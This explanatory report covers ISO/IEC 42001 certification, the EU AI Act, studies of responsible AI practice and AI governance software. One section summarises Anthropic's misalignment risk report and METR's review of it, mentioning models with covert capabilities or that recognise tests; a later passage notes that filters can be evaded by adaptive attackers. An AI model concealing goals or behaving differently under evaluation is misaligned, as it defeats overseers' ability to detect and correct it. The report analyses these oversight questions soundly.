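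Certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit every year, according to AI CERTs. After three years, the organisation needs a new full audit. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced its certificate in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

The organisation pays its certifier, which gives the certifier some reason to be lenient. The main safeguard is accreditation, in which a national accreditation body checks the certifier's competence and impartiality. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits Schellman. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service and its Dutch counterpart accredit the British certifier BSI, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025), a company press release. Certifiers can operate without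 accreditation, and IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* advises companies to choose a certifier registered with its national accreditation body.

Until July 2025, ISO had no published rules specifically for auditors of AI management systems. Auditors worked under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers audits of management systems in general. ISO/IEC 42006 now adds requirements for certification bodies that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that these requirements are meant to help certification bodies demonstrate that their work is competent, consistent and reliable, and that accreditation bodies can use them as criteria. AWS and several other large companies received their first certificates before these rules were published.

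Nobody seems to have a reliable count of certificates. ISO surveys certificates for its management standards every year, but the 2024 figures presented by GlobalSTD (2025) cover 16 standards and do not include ISO/IEC 42001. Estimates therefore rest largely on press releases, which are a poor basis for a count because some holders never announce a certificate and few companies would announce losing one. AI CERTs lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Anthropic and Darktrace among the holders and mentions dozens of smaller vendors.

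### What is inside the scope

The certificate covers an organisation's processes within a declared scope. Manimbo and Sigman call it "a very explicit scope", which includes the organisation's role, the function the AI supports and the names of the AI systems. AWS's announcement named four services (Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe), so a customer of any other AWS service would have learned little from it.

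Scope is the first thing to check on a certificate, and the Statement of Applicability is the second. The retailer could truthfully put "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on its website beside the chatbot it left out of the scope. A narrow scope can still be sensible, since a company may want to start with its riskiest system and add others once the process works.

### Why a certificate does not establish compliance with the EU AI Act

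The EU AI Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk. Most duties fall on the supplier, which must show that this particular system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. The retailer has lighter duties, including assigning competent people to oversee the software and telling applicants that it is in use. A certificate for the retailer's management system does not prove that the supplier or the retailer has met these duties. The Estonian standards body EVS describes the standard in *ISO/IEC 42001* as a framework that helps organisations meet their legal obligations but does not replace the law.

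A different kind of standard, called a harmonised standard, does have legal weight under the Act. The European Commission requests it from the European standards bodies and then lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The term is easy to confuse with ISO's "harmonized structure", which refers to the clause titles that ISO's management standards share.

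Europe's standards bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, and iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) lists the Slovenian edition. But adoption alone does not create the legal presumption. The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and the standards bodies have been writing a separate standard for that, EN 18286, which they released in draft for comment in October 2025. One reason for a separate standard is that ISO lets an organisation decide how much risk to accept, while the Act sets legal requirements to protect other people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

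The European standards are late. In October 2025, the standards bodies adopted exceptional measures to finish the main ones by the end of 2026, and each must still be listed in the Official Journal. The delay also affected the Act's timetable. Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This gives the retailer and its supplier longer to prepare, but existing laws on discrimination and data protection already apply to them.

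### Anthropic's certificate and METR's review

Anthropic, a frontier developer, is a good test of what a certificate can show because it has both a certificate and a detailed outside review of its claims about risk. Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system. It called the certification "independent validation" that it had a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks. The elements it listed included rigorous testing to verify that its systems behave as intended.

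The announcement does not name the systems in scope and refers readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate. Anthropic's support page on its certifications is about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API for developers, and gives no further detail on the scope.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), completed in August, covers the company's most capable models. One part concerns misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. That part makes eight claims, including that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but acknowledged limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

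METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, examined that argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

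Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during the publication process.

Schellman's certificate and METR's criticism are compatible. Schellman audited whether Anthropic had a working system for managing AI risks within the certified scope, while METR judged whether the evidence supported a particular conclusion about particular models. A company can identify a risk, assign it to someone, run every planned test, file the results and still lack the evidence to rule the risk out. It would still pass the audit if it had met the standard's requirements and its own.

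The certificate's scope may also matter. The support page suggests, but does not prove, that it covers only commercial products. If so, it could exclude Anthropic's use of its models for its own work, which the company's risk report treats as more likely to cause catastrophic harm than customers' use.

One reasonable defence of the standard is that an organisation may bring any risk into scope and add any control. Anthropic could put undetected misalignment in its risk register and make outside review one of its controls. If Anthropic's own rules required its risk reports to meet a certain standard of evidence, METR's criticisms could then count as nonconformities. Someone would have to find the cause, propose a remedy and check that it worked, and the auditors could ask about it at the next surveillance visit. Much the same routine caught the retailer's missing comparisons, and it could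 be valuable in a company where new models arrive every few months and people easily lose track of old warnings.

But Anthropic would have to choose to write such a rule, and the auditors would mostly check whether the company had followed it. Judging whether the new evidence was strong enough would still require people who understand misalignment and have enough access to the models to test the company's claims.

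## Do these programs, and the software sold for them, work?

Staff at many companies say responsible AI programs have changed how they work. But nobody seems to have shown that the programs, the certificates or the software reduce harm to the public, and few researchers have tried to measure that effect.

### What practitioners report

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the best review of practice. It covers 161 studies, published from 2019 to August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only two included a controlled experiment.

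The older studies describe improvised work, in which developers often discovered bias by chance or looked for it only after a public complaint. Metcalf and colleagues found in 2019 that some companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of searching for harmful biases. Studies since 2023 more often describe dedicated jobs, routine fairness tests and review boards, and at some companies good documentation now counts towards performance targets. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they reported a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

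The old problems remain, though. More than 120 of the 161 studies found gaps in knowledge or training, and more than 120 found that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than building and launching products. More than 100 found that the available tools and guidelines were too general for people's projects.

Weak training matters because the tools are easy to misuse. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 800 in the first group and 500 in the second are creditworthy. A model approves 90% of the creditworthy applicants in each group and nobody else. The model is perfectly fair by a measure called equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among creditworthy applicants. But it approves 72% of all applicants in the first group and 45% in the second, so it does badly on a measure called disparate impact, which compares those overall rates. Deng and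 colleagues report that practitioners often do not understand the difference. Balayn and colleagues found in 2023 that many ran every measure in a toolkit, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

Even well-trained staff often lack time. Product teams set the schedule, so a bias evaluation may have to fit into the days left before launch. Some practitioners fear that their work is becoming box-ticking. Startups struggle more than large technology companies, which have dedicated teams.

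Large corporate groups have trouble getting a program to reach every business unit. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examines LVMH, a luxury group with more than 50 business units. LVMH's AI charter formally applied to all of them, but in 2024 the group was still developing a central way to check compliance. Some units tested their models for fairness while others looked only at performance, and staff often had no single route for escalating a high-risk project. The researchers had no access to code or system data, and five of the nine co-authors worked at LVMH.

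The review by Deng and colleagues also has a commercial connection. Five of its nine co-authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft created Fairlearn, one of the toolkits it covers. However, what the review reports about staffing and training does little to promote the toolkits. A more serious limitation is that practitioners' reports cannot show that harm fell. A developer at a bank may truthfully say that her team now tests every model for bias, even if the bank wrongly rejects as many people as before. Most of the studies also concern older predictive models, so the findings may not apply to generative AI.

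### A certified startup

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) follows a startup that had about ten people in development and related roles and already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. None of its products counted as high-risk under the EU AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case that changed. Jarvers, the company's AI governance officer, reduced the relevant parts of the Act to 14 requirements. In November 2025, eight colleagues, most of them engineers, spent 90 minutes working out how to meet them, which the company's leaders considered the most time they could spare.

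The staff rated each requirement by its impact and the effort it would take. They rated requirements that helped users or themselves highly, such as logging what the AI did. They placed technical documentation and formal risk management, which they thought mainly served auditors and regulators, in the chart's "Money Pit" corner.

Over the next eight weeks, Jarvers tracked three of the resulting tasks:

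| Task | Staff time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Install a logging system | About 32 hours | Staff could trace errors that customers reported. The logs identified the customer's organisation but not the individual user, which would fall short of the Act's rules for some high-risk systems. |
| Check that users know they are dealing with AI | About 2 hours | The product already made this clear, so staff only had to document it. |
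| Draw diagrams of the software's structure | About 8 hours | Developers saw negligible value in them beyond compliance. |

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk process, and the company had one that satisfied its auditors. But one of the actions that came out of the workshop was to tell the development team about it. A company can evidently pass an audit while the people who build its products know little about its risk process.

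The workshop made some participants view governance more favourably, but seven of the eight still agreed afterwards that governance competes with product quality for time and money. Jarvers was studying a project that was also part of the job, so colleagues may have answered politely. An outside co-facilitator and a co-author with no ties to the company reduced this problem but did not remove it. The study shows that a short meeting can turn legal text into finished engineering tasks at one willing company, but it did not measure whether the product became safer.

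### Committees that never change a decision

A company's AI committee may convene "without any recorded instance of it altering a deployment decision". Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for applications built on language models.

This worry has a precedent. Edelman found that American employers responded to anti-discrimination law by building up personnel departments and formal procedures that could become detached from real reform. Courts sometimes accept such procedures as evidence of diligence even when practices have not changed. Deng and colleagues suspect that something similar may already be happening with responsible AI.

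The best evidence would be a record linking each proposal to the committee's decision and to the system the company eventually launched. Suppose a bank's committee considers 50 proposals in a year, approves 38 unchanged, approves nine with conditions and refuses three. An auditor could check whether the bank met the conditions on those nine. If the committee required a human signature on every loan above $20,000, the loan files should contain those signatures. The record should also include proposals that teams withdrew or changed after early objections.

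Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest tracking how often the people who review an AI system's individual outputs overrule it, how long each review takes, and what share of incidents the company resolves. Nobody has validated these measures, and Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers rarely measure override rates in real use.

An override rate is also hard to interpret by itself. If loan officers overrule a model in 1% of cases, the model may be excellent or the officers may be accepting whatever it recommends. The bank could find out by planting 20 applications with known errors among the real ones. The low rate is reassuring if the officers catch 18 of them, but if they catch only four, the bank has a problem it would not have found in its ordinary records.

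### Studies of ISO/IEC 42001

Research on ISO/IEC 42001 does not yet show what certification changes. *Assessment of the Benefits of the ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management System* (Mazzinghy, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports how 44 people in Brazilian logistics rated the relevance of 15 possible benefits, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers took these benefits from the literature, much of it about other standards. Customer satisfaction and operational efficiency were among the highest-rated.

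Mazzinghy and colleagues used LinkedIn and e-mail to recruit respondents who worked in logistics, whether or not their employers had adopted the standard. They gave the most experienced respondents half the weight in the ranking. The ranking is based on opinions about what the standard might do, and the study did not compare companies before and after they adopted it.

Later writers have overstated the survey's findings. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, cite the survey as one of two studies reporting operational benefits "following ISO 42001 implementation". A reader who saw only that sentence would reasonably think someone had measured an improvement.

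BSI and Bureau Veritas, which both sell certification, have published other favourable evidence. In a post on the AI Standards Hub, BSI described the benefits reported by 16 people it interviewed at organisations that adopted the standard early. Bureau Veritas' *How ISO 42001 Helps Organizations Build Trust in AI* (2026) presents a testimonial from one client, the digital development company Siili Solutions. This material may help a company plan its own project, but accounts from satisfied customers cannot show what would have happened without the certificate.

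### What older management standards suggest

ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO 14001, on environmental management, have existed for decades and have the same basic structure as ISO/IEC 42001. Companies certified to these older standards tend to perform better than others, but better-run companies are more likely to seek certification, so a simple comparison exaggerates its effect.

Li, Moffat and Kneller (2026) tried to separate the two explanations in *The economic value of accredited management systems certification*. They linked British certification records to company accounts from 2005 to 2024. The data covered 34,583 companies with ISO 9001 certificates and 14,060 with ISO 14001 certificates; 12,647 companies had both. They compared changes at newly certified companies with changes at similar uncertified ones. For example, if revenue per worker rose from £100,000 to £108,000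 at the certified companies and to £107,000 at the uncertified ones, the estimated effect would be £1,000.

The estimated average short-run effects of certification on revenue and productivity were small and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Productivity rose in construction, but that result is doubtful because the certified and uncertified companies there were following different trends before certification.

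The study's findings on resilience were more favourable. Companies certified before Brexit and the COVID-19 pandemic kept their revenue higher through those years than comparable companies did, and small and medium-sized businesses accounted for most of the difference. Orderly procedures may have helped, but the method cannot entirely rule out that well-run companies both seek certificates and cope better with shocks. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which accredits certifiers and has an interest in the spread of certification, was a partner in the research, according to its *Economic value of accredited management systems certification summary* (2026).

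Earlier research found larger benefits. Li and colleagues describe a 2005 study in which Corbett and colleagues compared publicly traded American manufacturers that adopted ISO 9000, the forerunner of ISO 9001, with similar companies that did not. Three years after certification, the adopters had much higher returns on assets than expected. In 2013, Manders and colleagues analyzed many studies and found that ISO 9001 was generally associated with higher sales but did not reliably reduce costs or improve profit ratios. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from customers who want to see a certificate.

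A company's motive for seeking certification also seems to affect the results. In a 2012 survey, 47% of respondents said they sought certification to improve their operations, 32% because customers required it and 13% to satisfy regulators. Companies that mainly want the certificate may make only the minimum changes, and researchers have documented "ceremonial" adoption that changed little.

These findings suggest that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may well help early adopters win customers, and that the work behind it may help companies that take it seriously. They are much weaker evidence that certification reduces harm. Li and colleagues measured financial outcomes even for ISO 14001, an environmental standard, so their results do not show whether certified factories polluted less. A manufacturer also has a strong financial reason to fix faulty products because customers return them, whereas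 a retailer may never hear from the parents its hiring software wrongly rejects.

A useful study of ISO/IEC 42001 would follow certified companies and similar uncertified ones for several years, and compare outcomes such as wrongful rejections, data leaks and the time to fix known faults. It would need to start well before certification, since companies often begin making changes one or two years earlier. It would also need to count incidents the same way at every company, because a good program may find and report more of them.

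### What AI governance software does

AI governance software helps a company run its program. Most of it does some combination of five jobs, which the retailer with the hiring software could use as follows:

| Job | What the software does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Find AI systems | Searches invoices, sign-in records and network traffic for AI tools | It misses a recruiter who pastes applications into a chatbot on a personal phone. |
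| Keep the inventory | Stores each system's owner, purpose, risk tier and next review date | The entry goes out of date when the supplier changes the model. |
| Map evidence to frameworks | Links one test report to the ISO, NIST and legal requirements it may support | It marks a requirement as met because a file exists, whatever the file contains. |
| Route approvals | Holds back a launch or update until the right person signs | The person signs without reading. |
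| Monitor or block use | Checks what goes into and comes out of a system, then raises an alert or stops it | It misses new kinds of misuse and blocks harmless work. |

Some of this software is clearly useful. It could have held back the retailer's untested update until staff approved it. A reminder about the overdue monthly comparison would also have helped.

Unregistered tools are harder to find, because network searches cannot detect a personal phone on a mobile connection and may miss AI features added to older software. A dashboard that lists 40 AI systems may therefore show only those that were easiest to find. An amnesty for staff who report their own tools might bring some of the others to light, especially if the company offers an approved alternative.

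Evidence mapping saves staff from uploading the same report several times, but it can make weak evidence look strong. The retailer's comparison of pass rates showed a clear breach of its own limit, but software that checked only whether someone had uploaded the comparison on time would have shown a green tick. Chaturvedi and colleagues call documentation the cheapest mechanism and the easiest to mistake for accountability. A document written at launch may describe a model that has since changed, and a log can prove that a system produced an answer but not that the answer was right.

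When leaks are rare, even an accurate monitoring filter can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose staff send 100,000 messages a day to a company chatbot, and 100 of them contain confidential customer data. A filter that catches 95% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in eleven would be correct. If the filter blocks every flagged message, some frustrated employees will probably switch to their personal accounts, which the company can't monitor. Deliberate attacks are even harder to stop, since developers usually test filters against fixed lists of known attacks and real attackers can adapt.

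### Vendors and the market

Several kinds of supplier sell or give away these tools:

- Specialist AI governance companies concentrate on inventories, evidence and approvals.
- Makers of privacy, compliance and risk software add AI features to products that their customers already use.
- Cloud and AI companies build controls into their own platforms. This is convenient, but the controls may not cover other suppliers' systems.
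- Monitoring and security companies record or filter what AI systems do. The startup in Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos's study used a free tool of this kind, Langfuse.
- Free toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 test models for bias, and leave the rest of the program to the company.

The boundary between AI platforms and specialist governance software may not last. Gartner's *How to Build a Responsible AI Program in a Large Organization* predicts that three-quarters of AI platforms will have built-in responsible AI and oversight features by 2027, which would increase competition for the specialist vendors.

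Gartner predicts that AI regulation will cover 75% of the world's economies by 2030 and drive $1 billion in compliance spending. The $1 billion figure is a poor estimate of the software market because compliance spending could include lawyers, auditors and staff, and Gartner does not say whether the figure covers one year or several. Gartner also sells research and advice on technology purchases, so it benefits when companies believe they need help with AI governance.

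Spending on the software would not show that it works, and there seems to be no independent study comparing incidents at companies with and without it. Before signing a contract, a buyer could set up ten AI tools without telling the vendor, including one inside older software and one on an employee's own account, and count how many the product finds. The buyer could also upload a failed test report and see whether the dashboard still turns green.
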